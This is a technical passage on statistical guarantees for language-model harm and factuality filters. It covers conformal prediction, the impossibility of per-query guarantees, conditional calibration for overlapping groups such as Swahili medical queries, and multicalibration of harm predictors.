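These results leave a wide gap. With 100,000 examples and δ = 10%, δn/log²(n) is about 75, while the impossibility result starts at a VC dimension of 200,002. Real collections of groups can reach the impossible range when data are scarce. Language models commonly represent a text as several thousand numbers, and a developer might want to protect every group that a linear classifier could pick out using those numbers. With 4,096 numbers, the collection of these groups has a VC dimension of 4,097. If queries were spread continuously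 over that space, the trivial solution would be the best available for any calibration set of up to 2,047 examples.

### What the theorems assume

#### No assumptions about the distribution

The altered distribution Q changes suddenly around x. Assuming that similar queries have similar outcomes rules out Q and makes nearby examples evidence about x.

Lei and Wasserman used this to build a method that divides the space of queries into small cubes, calibrates each one separately, and shrinks the cubes as the data grow. Its coverage guarantee within each cube holds for any distribution of the data. If the distribution of outcomes changes gradually from query to query, coverage also approaches the target at every point. They demonstrated the method by predicting the fuel economy of about 400 cars from their horsepower. A standard linear regression had roughly the right coverage overall, but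 its band was too wide for weak engines and too narrow for powerful ones. Calibrating separately in eight ranges of horsepower produced a band that followed the data.

With many features, getting close to the ideal band takes too much data to be practical. Under one standard smoothness condition, the difference between the method's band and the ideal one shrinks at the rate (log n/n)^(1/(d+3)), where n is the sample size and d is the number of features, and no method can improve on that rate. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the difference takes 16 times as much data with one feature and 8,192 times as much with ten. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) obtains a similar rate for a method that gives nearby examples more weight. The paper keeps average calibration as its main approach because it works for any sample size and for complex inputs.

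Smoothness is also a risky assumption for language models. A translation or a change of wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, and attackers search for such changes. The calibration data can't confirm the assumption, for the same reason they can't rule out Q.

Some answers need no such assumption because a program can check them. A proof checker's acceptance of a proof shows that this particular answer is correct, regardless of earlier answers. The impossibility theorem concerns harms that the system has to infer from labelled examples.

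#### Queries that never recur

The theorem does not cover queries that have a positive probability of recurring. Vovk points out that a method can calibrate on the repeats of such a query and ignore all other examples. Text is discrete, so strictly speaking every prompt that anyone might send has some positive probability, and the theorem in its exact form does not apply to chatbots.

For rare prompts this makes almost no difference. If a prompt has probability p, then n calibration examples include it with probability 1−(1−p)^n. Following the same proof, a filter with a pointwise bound of α, counted per query received, can answer the prompt with probability at most

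α + 1 − (1−p)^n.

For a prompt that makes up one query in a million, with 1,000 calibration examples and α = 1%, the limit is 1.1%.

A guarantee is possible for a single common prompt, because the 99 harmless examples needed at α = 1% can all be repeats of that prompt. A random sample would need about 990,000 queries to include 99 copies of a prompt that makes up one in 10,000 queries. A developer could instead generate 99 replies to the prompt and have them all labelled. This would protect people who ask common questions, although the guarantee would still average over everyone who sends the prompt.

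#### Informative output

A system can satisfy a pointwise guarantee by refusing every request in words that people have checked, or by choosing from a small set of vetted replies, if each is safe for anyone who might receive it. Its safety then comes from the replies themselves and requires no inference from calibration data to new queries.

Under the theorem, a useful system may still be safe for every query, but no one can prove this from a finite sample without further assumptions.

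### Limiting how unevenly failures fall

*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) suggests relaxing the demand for validity at each individual query and treating approximate validity as one aim among several. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including guarantees for groups and for weighted averages over queries. However, in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) show that a guarantee for every non-negative weighting is equivalent to a guarantee at each individual query, and therefore just as impossible.

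Their own proposal treats the failure rate as a function of the query and limits its overall size. A marginal guarantee limits the average of the query-level harm rate μ(x), and a pointwise guarantee limits its maximum. Between them is the L^k norm:

(average of μ(x)^k)^(1/k) ≤ α.

At k = 1, this condition is the marginal guarantee. Larger values of k give more weight to queries with high failure rates, and as k grows the condition approaches the pointwise guarantee. The share of queries with a failure rate μ(x) of at least ε is at most (α/ε)^k. With α = 10%, at most half of all queries can have a failure rate of 20% or more when k = 1, a quarter when k = 2 and an eighth when k = 3.

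A similar calculation applies to groups. A group with share π_g of traffic and harm rate r_g contributes at least π_g · r_g^k to the average of μ(x)^k, so r_g is at most α/π_g^(1/k). The second column of the table gives this limit for a group with 0.5% of traffic when α = 1%.

| k | Highest harm rate in the group | Failures allowed per million queries if each query always or never fails |
|---|---|---|
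| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 100 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 1 |

The last column shows why this protection is hard to obtain. If every query either always fails or never does, then μ(x)^k equals μ(x), and the overall failure rate can be at most α^k. Data with one outcome per query can't rule this out, so a distribution-free method must always stay within the limit in the last column.

Repeated outcomes for the same query would help, because two independent outcomes both fail with probability μ(x)², so pairs give direct evidence about k = 2. Lee and Ren cite an earlier method that uses such data. A chatbot developer can produce them by generating two replies to each calibration prompt and having both labelled. In the traffic example, both replies would fail for 0.185% of prompts, about 18 times the 0.01% expected if every conversation had the same 1% chance of failure. This test could reveal that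 harm is concentrated before anyone knew which language was affected, but it would miss differences between people who send the same prompt.

Lee and Ren lack repeated outcomes for each query, so they use neighboring queries. Their method picks random locations in the space of queries and assigns two calibration examples to each, giving more weight to closer examples. It then chooses the smallest threshold at which the weighted frequency of double failures is low enough. The guarantee is distribution-free and holds for any sample size, but it limits only the failure rate averaged over the neighborhood of each location. That average can hide a much higher failure rate on a few queries.

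In one simulation, a single feature ranged from 0 to 10, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 when the feature was at most 8 and 5 when it was higher. The target was for prediction intervals to miss the true value 20% of the time. With intervals of constant width, split conformal prediction missed far more often than that for some queries, probably those above 8. The L² method produced wider intervals and had lower miss rates for most queries. When the score adapted to the noise, the two methods produced similar intervals.

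In a rough calculation that assumes the predictions are otherwise exact, intervals of ±1.81 would miss 20% of outcomes overall, but 7% below 8 and 72% above it. With k = 2, an L² limit of 20% on the unsmoothed rate would require intervals of ±3.8, about twice as wide. These would still miss 45% of outcomes in the noisy region above 8, more than twice the target rate.

A second simulation had ten features, each between 0 and 5. The smoothed rate met its L² target, and the unsmoothed rate came close. But the neighborhoods were very large. Two points chosen uniformly at random from this space are typically about 6.5 apart, and even with the narrowest weighting, an example at that distance counted 43% as much as one at the center. So the result is weak evidence that the method would protect a small group. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most uses, because with larger values the intervals are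 too wide to be practical unless the sample is very large.

### When language model outputs can be certified

Even a guarantee that averages over all released answers can be unattainable. Kotte's minimum abstention rate, (μ−α)/(1−α), comes from the model's overall unfiltered error rate μ, so it would still apply if every query recurred and the developer knew the true distribution.

The minimum share of outputs that the filter must withhold is higher when the largest possible loss, M, is below 1, because each withheld output removes less loss. This minimum is (μ−α)/(M−α). With μ = 20%, α = 10% and M = 0.5, the filter must withhold at least 25% of outputs, compared with 11% when M = 1.

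A real filter usually has to withhold more than this minimum. Kotte divides the excess into two parts. The first arises when too few outputs have the maximum loss, so the filter has to withhold some that are only partly wrong. The second arises when the score ranks some good outputs below bad ones. If each output is simply right or wrong, only the ranking matters. If the score contains no information about errors, the released answers have the same error rate as the rest, so the filter has to withhold everything. In the pointwise theorem, the filter is in this position for every query it has not seen, because it can't determine whether its score is informative there.

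Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target (up to 20%) and could certify between 51 and 80 of them (7% to 11%), depending on the statistical bound. Most of the successes came from extracting data into a fixed format, where the average error rate was about 3%. When Kotte relaxed the target to 40%, the best bound certified 28% of combinations for picking out names, 19% for multiple-choice questions and 13% for open-ended factual questions.

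The minimum abstention rates do not support Kotte's conclusion that the ratio of μ to α, rather than the bound or the score, determines how difficult certification is. At a 10% target, these rates averaged 40% for picking out names, 36% for multiple-choice questions and 58% for factual questions, so a filter with a perfect score and enough data could have released 42% to 64% of outputs. Almost none of these combinations could be certified at that target, which suggests that weak scores were a large part of the problem. The best general score measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. On the datasets for these three tasks, it ranked a correct output above an incorrect one 60% to 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

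Kotte also proved that if a population can change without limit and a filter receives harm labels only for the answers it releases, no procedure can guarantee that the harm rate among released answers always stays below the target, unless the filter releases nothing. This is because the filter has no labels from the new population before its first release. A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers had no violations in the transfers between datasets, most of which had failed with a fixed threshold. On easier data, where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. To use such a monitor, a developer would need people or a reliable program to label the withheld answers.

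## Guarantees for overlapping groups and graded features

A person who asks a medical question in Swahili belongs to at least two groups. A service can meet its harm limit for each group and still fail this person too often. Suppose half of all queries are in English and half in Swahili, half of the queries in each language are medical, and the harm rates are as follows:

| | Medical | Other topics | All topics |
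|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Swahili | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Both languages | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A model can meet a 1% failure limit for each language and each topic while failing on 2% of Swahili medical questions and 2% of English questions on other topics. Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). Bairaktari, Wu and Wu note in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) that legally protected groups, such as those defined by race and gender, naturally overlap.

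The failure rate in an intersection can exceed the groups' limits by more when the intersection is a small part of both groups. If a tenth of Swahili queries are medical and a tenth of medical queries are in Swahili, a 1% limit on each group's failure rate allows up to 10% of Swahili medical queries to fail.

Separate calibration requires each query to belong to exactly one group, so a developer would have to calibrate every combination of language and topic on its own. Twenty languages and twenty topics make 400 combinations. Other features, such as how famous the subject of a question is, have no natural boundaries between groups.

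### Reweighting the population

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle both problems by describing groups as weights. Let L be 1 if the answer to query x fails and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) be a weight that says how much the query counts. The failure rate is exactly α at every single query (apart from a set with zero probability) if and only if

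average of f(x) · (L − α) = 0 for every weighting f.

If every query has a failure rate of α, every weighted average of the failure rates is also α. Conversely, if some set of queries has a higher rate, a weighting of 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere gives an average above α.

Satisfying this condition for every f would amount to a pointwise guarantee, which no useful method can provide without assumptions about the data. Gibbs and colleagues therefore require it only for a class of weightings that the developer chooses.

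- If the class contains only constants, every query counts equally and the condition is the marginal guarantee.
- If f is 1 for Swahili queries and 0 for all others, the condition says that Swahili queries fail at rate α. A class can contain such an indicator for each of many groups, and the groups may overlap.
- If f increases with a feature, such as the number of people who read about a topic, the condition limits an average in which popular topics count more.

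A class built from several weightings also contains all their sums and multiples. If the weightings are a constant, a Swahili indicator and a medical indicator, each combination gives weight a to English non-medical queries, a+b to Swahili non-medical queries, a+c to English medical queries and a+b+c to Swahili medical queries. The table's harm rates in these four cells differ from 1% by +1, −1, −1 and +1 percentage points, in that order. The weighted sum of these differences is a − (a+b) − (a+c) + (a+b+c), which is zero for any a, b and c, so no weighting in the class can detect the problem.

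### Fitting a threshold that depends on the query

The method replaces the single conformal threshold with a function of the query. In the conformal factuality filter, for example, an answer's score is the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. An answer keeps at least one false claim if its score is above the threshold, so a higher threshold gives more protection.

To fit the threshold, Gibbs and colleagues use quantile regression, which minimizes a quantity called the pinball loss. For a score S and a threshold t, the loss is

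(1−α)(S − t) if S is at least t, and α(t − S) if S is below t.

With α = 10%, raising t by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.9 times that amount for each score above t and increases it by 0.1 times that amount for each score below t. These changes cancel when one score in ten is above t, so the best single threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores. Ordinary split conformal prediction is the special case in which t must be the same for every query.

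For a richer class, the steps are:

1. Choose the weightings to protect, and let the threshold function g(x) be any combination of them.
2. For a new query, guess a score S and add it to the n calibration scores.
3. Fit g to all n+1 scores by minimizing the total pinball loss.
4. Keep the guess if it is at or below the fitted threshold for the new query. The highest guess kept is the threshold to use.

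The guarantee follows because the threshold and the weightings come from the same class. At the minimum, shifting g slightly in the direction of any weighting f can't reduce the total loss. Apart from the contribution of scores exactly on the fitted threshold, the sum of f(x)·(L − α) over the n+1 examples is therefore zero. When the guess equals the true score, the new query is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its expected value of f(x)·(L − α) is also zero.

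Scores exactly on the threshold count as successes, which makes the method slightly too cautious. If scores are continuous, coverage in a group with share π_g is at least 1−α and at most

1 − α + d/((n+1)π_g),

where d is the number of groups. With ten groups, a group that expects 500 calibration examples gets at most about two percentage points more coverage than the target. A version that randomizes the threshold removes the excess, but then the same answer can lose a claim on one occasion and keep it on another.

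### Why an intersection needs its own term

With indicators for Swahili and medical queries, the threshold is

g(x) = base + (Swahili term, if the query is in Swahili) + (medical term, if it is medical).

The threshold for a Swahili medical question has to equal the base plus the Swahili and medical terms, even if a different threshold would be right for that combination. Suppose the four combinations of language and topic are equally common and scores are exponentially distributed, with mean 2 for Swahili medical questions and mean 1 for the other three combinations. With plenty of data and α = 1%, the fitted base is 4.04 and each term adds 2.02.

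| Cell | Fitted threshold | Failure rate | Threshold needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, other | 4.04 | 1.77% | 4.61 |
| English, medical | 6.05 | 0.23% | 4.61 |
| Swahili, other | 6.05 | 0.23% | 4.61 |
| Swahili, medical | 8.07 | 1.77% | 9.21 |

Each language and each topic fails exactly 1% of the time overall, as in a milder version of the checkerboard. English questions on non-medical topics are also underprotected, even though they aren't difficult, because the regression raised the Swahili and medical terms, which increased protection for Swahili medical questions, and then lowered the base term to bring the averages back to 1%.

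A fourth term that applies only to Swahili medical questions would correct all four cells, but it needs its own data. As with separate calibration, a group with fewer than 99 calibration examples gets an infinite threshold at α = 1%, so the filter removes everything. If Swahili medical questions make up 0.05% of traffic, a random sample would need about 198,000 conversations to include 99 of them.

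A graded feature can improve coverage for groups that have no separate term. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities, with 650 communities for calibration and a coverage target of 90%. Their class included each community's percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. Coverage matched the target when they weighted communities by any of these percentages, whereas split conformal prediction met it only overall. Coverage also improved in communities where a racial group's percentage was especially high, although the class had no indicators for those communities and so gave no guarantee for them.

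For age and income, they used a much more flexible set of smooth functions. A regression with at least as many terms as examples can pass through every score, which makes its prediction intervals infinitely wide, so they added a penalty on complicated functions. The penalty makes coverage miss the target for some weightings, but the size of the error can be estimated from the fitted function. In the crime data, estimated coverage was below target in older communities and above it in rich ones. The estimates were accurate for the two weightings they checked against test data.

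### Groups that the developer cannot observe

Many services don't know whether a user is a minor or which country they live in. Bairaktari and colleagues allow fractional membership, so a person with a 30% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.3 of a member. These membership weights can depend on the true outcome as well as the query. The guarantee then applies to the actual group if the probabilities are correct.

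They tested this on income predictions for people in up to 31 US states. Each person's state was hidden at prediction time, so a model estimated the probability that they lived in each state. The method brought average coverage by state closer to the target than either a single threshold or a method that used the strictest state's threshold for everyone.

A second test involved detecting toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by the demographic attributes mentioned in a comment and by whether it was toxic. The method came closest to the target when groups had more than 500 calibration examples on average. With an average of 250, there was too little data for the more detailed groups to improve protection, and the method did worse than using one threshold for toxic comments and another for the rest.

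### Changes in the mix of queries

A weighting can also describe a change in the population. If a language grows from 0.5% to 2% of traffic, each of its queries becomes four times as common, and every other query becomes 0.985 times as common. The weighting for this change is a combination of a constant and the language's indicator, so a method that includes both in its class keeps its coverage after the change, even if no one predicted it. The same applies to gradual changes, such as a shift towards questions about obscure people, if the class contains a weighting that matches the shift.

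Statisticians call this a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of queries changes while the probability of each outcome for a given query stays the same. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) describes the standard correction for a single known shift, which weights each calibration example by how much more common queries like it have become. The method of Gibbs and colleagues covers every shift in the class at once. Neither method helps if an update makes the model answer the same queries differently.

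### From coverage to other losses

*Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from coverage to the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the filter tightens. The proof needs a function whose slope with respect to the threshold is the loss minus α. The pinball loss is such a function for coverage, and Blot and colleagues construct one for other losses by integrating the loss minus α over the threshold. The expected loss is then at most α under every non-negative weighting in the class, including indicators of overlapping groups.

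Cherian and colleagues instead set a tolerance for the loss, such as three false claims, and limit the probability of exceeding it. Their method also requires that the loss never rise as the filter removes more claims, and that it be zero when the filter removes them all.

Blot and colleagues also choose the class automatically. For images, they train a network to predict the right threshold for each image, then use the features in its last hidden layer as the weightings. In a test on gut polyps, the system had to mark at least 90% of each polyp's pixels on average, and it marked 90.6%. Ordinary conformal risk control gave about the same level of protection but produced more false alarms. Of the pixels it marked, 39.5% belonged to a polyp, compared with 45.7% for the adaptive thresholds.

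The formal guarantee in that test is less clear. The network supplied 1,024 features, but calibration and testing together used only 798 images. With more features than calibration examples, a regression without a penalty can fit every score, and a penalty adds an error term to the guarantee.

### Biographies of famous and obscure people

Cherian and colleagues applied the conditional method to the factuality filter. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a short biography of each person. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims, and a language model checked each claim against relevant Wikipedia passages. A biography failed if more than three false claims remained after filtering.

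They measured fame by the number of views each person's Wikipedia page received in January 2023. The threshold was a cubic function of this number, with four coefficients to fit. They compared this varying threshold with a single fixed one in 200 trials, each using 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and reported results for five groups defined by page views.

With a single threshold, the failure rate varied with the person's fame, but with the conditional threshold it was close to the target in all five groups. The filter did this by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, where the model was less certain. People who asked about obscure subjects therefore got more reliable but shorter biographies.

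The class contained powers of the view count but no indicators for these five groups, so the theorem guarantees the target only for averages weighted by cubic functions of page views, not for each group. The groups' rates were still even, which suggests that the right threshold changed smoothly with fame. A group that differed from its neighbors for another reason, such as people who share a name with someone famous, could still have a high failure rate.

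The labels might also be less accurate for obscure people. If a person's Wikipedia page is short, a true claim may have no support there and be labeled false. The filter would then remove more claims than necessary.

### Weaker guarantees for harder questions

If a filter has to remove most of an answer to reach 90% reliability, a user might prefer the full answer with a warning that it is less reliable. Cherian and colleagues' level-adaptive method allows this by letting α depend on the question. The 90% filter had removed nearly all of the answer about the shingles vaccine, but the adaptive method kept almost all of it at a level of 63%.

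They tested it on medical questions from four sources, with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used part of the data to learn α(x), the permitted failure rate for question x. For each question in this part, they found the smallest failure rate that let the filter keep at least 70% of the claims. They then fitted a regression to predict this rate from features such as the length of the question and answer, and limited α(x) to between 10% and 50%. Finally, they calibrated the threshold on separate data, using each question's own α(x) in the pinball loss.

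The guarantee is that, among answers in a named group with stated probabilities of, say, 70% to 80%, the share with no false claims equals the average stated probability. In 100 trials, each with 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and approximately matched the observed shares of answers with no false claims. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

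This works only if the class contains weightings that depend on the stated probability. In a simulation where the class contained only a constant weighting, the stated probabilities were right on average but unrelated to the true ones.

Like the 90% guarantee, these results depend on the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written some of the reference answers.

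The level-adaptive method also does not protect all groups equally. Among answers with a stated probability of 63%, 37% contain a false claim. If one group's questions are harder, its answers will fail more often, and the method only ensures that users know this. When Cherian and colleagues required that no false claims remain in biographies and that most of the text survive, the stated probability was rarely above 50%, so they allowed three false claims.

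A better confidence score reduces the need for this compromise, but how developers train it matters. In a simulation, Cherian and colleagues trained a score to give short prediction intervals while requiring coverage only on average, and coverage was extremely poor where the data were noisiest. When they trained the score through the conditional method, coverage stayed nearly even.

### Sets of sampled answers

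Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the same regression to sets of answers. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), samples several answers to a question, scores each with a separate verifier model and returns those that pass a threshold. The set succeeds if it contains at least one correct answer. This is a weaker requirement than the factuality filter's, because the set can also contain wrong answers and the user isn't told which answers are correct.

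The threshold depends on the question's estimated difficulty. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B answered each question five times, and the average verifier score of these answers was the estimate of difficulty. The table shows results for a 95% target. The questions were sorted by difficulty and split into five equal groups, and the worst group is the one with the lowest coverage.

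| Method | Coverage, all questions | Coverage, worst group | Answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| CFC, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| CFC-PAC, full sets | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

Compared with a single threshold, CFC raised coverage in the worst group by almost nine points and halved the number of answers. But coverage in that group was still more than six points below the target. Returning only the top answer gave nearly the same protection as CFC, with less than half as many answers. A learned threshold without the conformal correction did as well as CFC in the worst group, so most of the gain came from taking difficulty into account.

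The smaller sets come partly from a step that the theorem does not cover. After applying the threshold, the shortened version discards every accepted answer sampled later than the best-scoring one, which could remove the only correct answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the shortened version had 76.2% coverage against a target of 80%. The full sets had 80.1% coverage, and their worst-group coverage was 76.3%, compared with 65.1% for a single threshold.

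CFC-PAC is meant to give a high-probability guarantee for the calibration set actually in use. It is not distribution-free, because it requires that the distribution of scores for a given question have no sudden jumps. The guarantee covers only the average over all questions, so it does not protect hard ones. The proof also has a gap, because it applies the coverage theorem for an unpenalized regression to a penalized one, although Gibbs and colleagues show that a penalty can reduce coverage. In their simulations, Ye and colleagues set η, the permitted chance that the guarantee is false, to 0.90.

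### What a richer class costs

The developer has to choose the class before calibration, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups outside it. Learning the features from data, as Blot and colleagues do, avoids this choice but leaves it unclear whom the guarantee protects. For example, a network trained to predict thresholds may not learn to represent a language with few examples. Developers could inspect where the method fails and add terms, but reusing the calibration data this way weakens the guarantee, though Gibbs and colleagues expect small adjustments to do little harm. The literature on multicalibration addresses the much harder problem of searching systematically for unknown groups.

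Adding irrelevant features can also make prediction intervals longer, as Gibbs and colleagues found in a simulation where none of the features were related to the outcome. For a language model, the equivalent would be removing more true claims, or declining more questions, to protect groups that were never at higher risk.

The method as described would need a new regression for every guessed score for every new query. Gibbs and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving that if the method keeps one guess, it also keeps every lower one. They can then search for the highest guess kept, and for simple classes they can update an existing regression instead of fitting a new one. The time per query still increases with the number of terms. Bairaktari and colleagues leave out the guessed score and fit a single regression for all queries, which is faster but makes the lower bound on coverage only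 approximate. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage from this kind of regression was clearly too low once there was one term for every 10 to 20 calibration examples.

The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues, like that of split conformal prediction, averages over calibration sets. In their simulations, overall coverage stayed close to the target from one calibration set to the next, but the largest error across individual weightings grew with the number of features.

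Bairaktari and colleagues prove a bound for the calibration set in use, but it requires enormous samples. With probability at least 1−η, a group's coverage differs from the target by at most

(1/π_g) · [C√(d/n) + d/n + (1−α)√(2 ln(4/η)/n)],

for α up to 50%, where d is the number of groups and C is a constant that they do not specify. For a group with a tenth of traffic, α = 1% and η = 0.05, the last term alone exceeds one percentage point unless n is at least 8.6 million.

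A developer who needs assurance about particular groups can get it with far less data by testing the finished filter on new examples. For a 1% limit, a few hundred harmless answers per group can be enough.

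## Multicalibration

The methods described so far fix a permitted harm rate and then calibrate a threshold to meet it. A developer can instead train a harm predictor, which estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, and choose the threshold later. A single threshold protects every group only if the estimates are right within each group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires the estimates to be right within each of many overlapping groups.

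### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

A query's predicted risk is the probability of harm that the predictor assigns to it. Given a collection of groups chosen by the developer, the predictor can have any of these properties:

- **Calibration:** among all queries with predicted risk v, the harm rate is v.
- **Multiaccuracy:** within every group in the collection, the average predicted risk equals the group's harm rate.
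- **Multicalibration:** within every group in the collection, the harm rate among queries with predicted risk v is v.

Suppose half of all queries are in English and half in Swahili. In each language, the predictor predicts a 2% chance of harm for half of the queries and a 10% chance for the other half. The last four columns give possible harm rates for the same predictions.

| Queries | Predicted risk | Calibrated only | Multiaccurate only | Calibrated and multiaccurate | Multicalibrated |
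|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| English | 10% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Swahili | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Swahili | 10% | 12% | 8% | 8% | 10% |

The calibrated predictor's ratings of 2% and 10% match the average rates of harm among the queries that receive them, but it underestimates the risk in Swahili, where it predicts 6% on average and 7.5% of answers are harmful. The multiaccurate predictor gives the correct average of 6% for each language, but 4% of answers to the queries it rates at 2% are harmful. The fifth column shows a predictor that passes both checks and is still wrong in every row. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) call this combination calibrated multiaccuracy in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*.

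Predictions are never exactly right, so researchers measure how far they are off. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the multicalibration error as

the maximum over groups g of Σ_v π_{g,v} · |v − r_{g,v}|,

where π_{g,v} is the share of all queries that belong to group g and have predicted risk v, and r_{g,v} is their harm rate. In the fifth column, each language has two rows that each hold 25% of queries and are off by 2 percentage points, so the error is 1 point.

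The formula weights each group's errors by the group's share of all queries, so it allows larger errors in small groups. If the multicalibration error is at most ε, predictions for a group with share π_g can be off by ε/π_g on average. With ε = 0.01, the bound for a language with 0.5% of traffic is 2, which gives no protection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors relative to each group's size, but their method needs more data as the smallest group shrinks.

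### The correction algorithm

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose can start from any predictor:

1. Sort the queries into narrow ranges of predicted risk, so that each range contains many of them.
2. For every group and every range, compare the average predicted risk with the harm rate in labelled data.
3. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, add it to the predictions for that group's queries in that range.
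4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

A correction in one group can disturb another group that overlaps with it, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends. The proof that it does uses the predictor's mean squared error. Let Y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a correction applies to a share p of all queries, which have predicted risk v and harm rate v + Δ. Among these queries, the squared error after the correction is

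E[(Y − v − Δ)²] = E[(Y − v)²] − 2Δ·E[Y − v] + Δ² = E[(Y − v)²] − Δ²,

because the average of Y − v is Δ. The squared error over all queries therefore falls by pΔ². It can't fall below zero, so if every correction has at least a certain size, there can only be a limited number of them.

For example, suppose 1% of answers are harmful and the predictor starts by assigning 1% to every query. Its mean squared error is 0.0099. If the algorithm corrects only differences of at least 2 percentage points that affect at least 0.1% of queries, each correction lowers the squared error by at least 0.0000004, so the algorithm must stop after at most 24,750 corrections.

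#### Two rounds on overlapping groups

Suppose the collection contains two groups, Swahili queries and medical queries, and each combination of language and topic makes up a quarter of traffic. The predictor starts at 5% for everyone, the correct overall average.

| Queries | True harm rate | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, other topics | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
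| English, medical | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Swahili, other topics | 5% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Swahili, medical | 11% | 5% | 8% | 11% |

At the start, the harm rate is 8% for Swahili queries and 7% for medical ones. The difference between the predicted and actual rates is larger for Swahili, so round 1 adds 3 percentage points to all Swahili predictions. This lowers the mean squared error by 0.5 × 0.03², or 0.00045.

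The medical queries now have two predicted values. Those predicted at 8% are the Swahili ones, and their actual harm rate is 11%. Round 2 raises their prediction by 3 percentage points, which lowers the squared error by another 0.000225.

Round 2 also leaves the Swahili group with an error. The only Swahili queries still predicted at 8% are on other topics, and their harm rate is 5%. A third round corrects their prediction to 5%, a fourth lowers the prediction for English medical queries to 3%, and the algorithm stops.

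The algorithm found the right prediction for Swahili medical questions even though the collection has no group for that combination. A threshold regression would have needed a separate term for it. But the algorithm succeeded only because round 1 had given the medical queries different predictions. In the earlier checkerboard example, every language and every topic has a harm rate of exactly 1%, so predicting 1% for everyone is already multicalibrated and the algorithm would make no corrections.

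English queries on other topics belong to neither group, so their prediction stays at 5%, five times the true rate. If the collection also included the group of all queries, further rounds would lower this prediction to 1%.

#### Reusing data and choosing ranges

The algorithm estimates harm rates from a limited sample. Each round's comparisons depend on earlier corrections, so a developer who reuses the same examples can make corrections that fit noise in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much any single example can influence the result.

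The width of the ranges also matters, because a narrow range may contain too few examples to estimate a harm rate, while a wide one can hide errors. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) analyze an alternative, based on earlier work by Tax and colleagues, that sorts predictions into ranges only once, at the end. Each round trains a new model that receives the previous prediction as an extra input, and training stops when the squared error no longer improves. They prove that the final sorting is necessary in general. They also find that the method does not remove the disadvantage of using ranges, because the models have to be more flexible and therefore need more data.

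### From predicted risk to a limit on harm

Suppose a service releases an answer only if its predicted risk is at most c. If the predictor is multicalibrated, each group's selective risk, the harm rate among its released answers, equals the average predicted risk of those answers, so it is also at most c. This holds for every group in the collection and every cut-off, so the service can lower its cut-off from 2% to 1% without recalibrating.

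The weaker properties, calibration and multiaccuracy, do not give this protection. With a cut-off of 2%, the calibrated and multiaccurate predictor in the first table would release Swahili answers that are harmful 4% of the time.

If the predictor has multicalibration error ε, the limit is looser. Let p_g be the share of group g's queries that the service answers. Harmful answers released to the group then make up at most c·π_g·p_g + ε of all queries. Dividing by π_g·p_g, the share of all queries that are in the group and answered, gives a harm rate of at most

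c + ε/(π_g · p_g).

If c = 1%, ε = 0.001 and 80% of queries are answered, the limit is 2.25% for a group that makes up 10% of traffic, but 26% for a language that makes up 0.5%.

The cut-off can also leave a group without answers. After the four rounds in the example, a cut-off of 5% would withhold every answer to a medical question in Swahili and release everything else. To do better, the predictor would need features that distinguish the harmful answers in this group from the 89% that are harmless.

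### Multivalid prediction and other kinds of risk

Jung, Noarov, Ramalingam and Roth applied the same idea to conformal thresholds in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022). In its full form, multivalid prediction requires coverage of 1−α within every group at every value of the threshold. If it required only the right coverage within each group, a method could set the threshold too low for half of a group and too high for the other half, and coverage of 80% and 100% would average to the 90% target.

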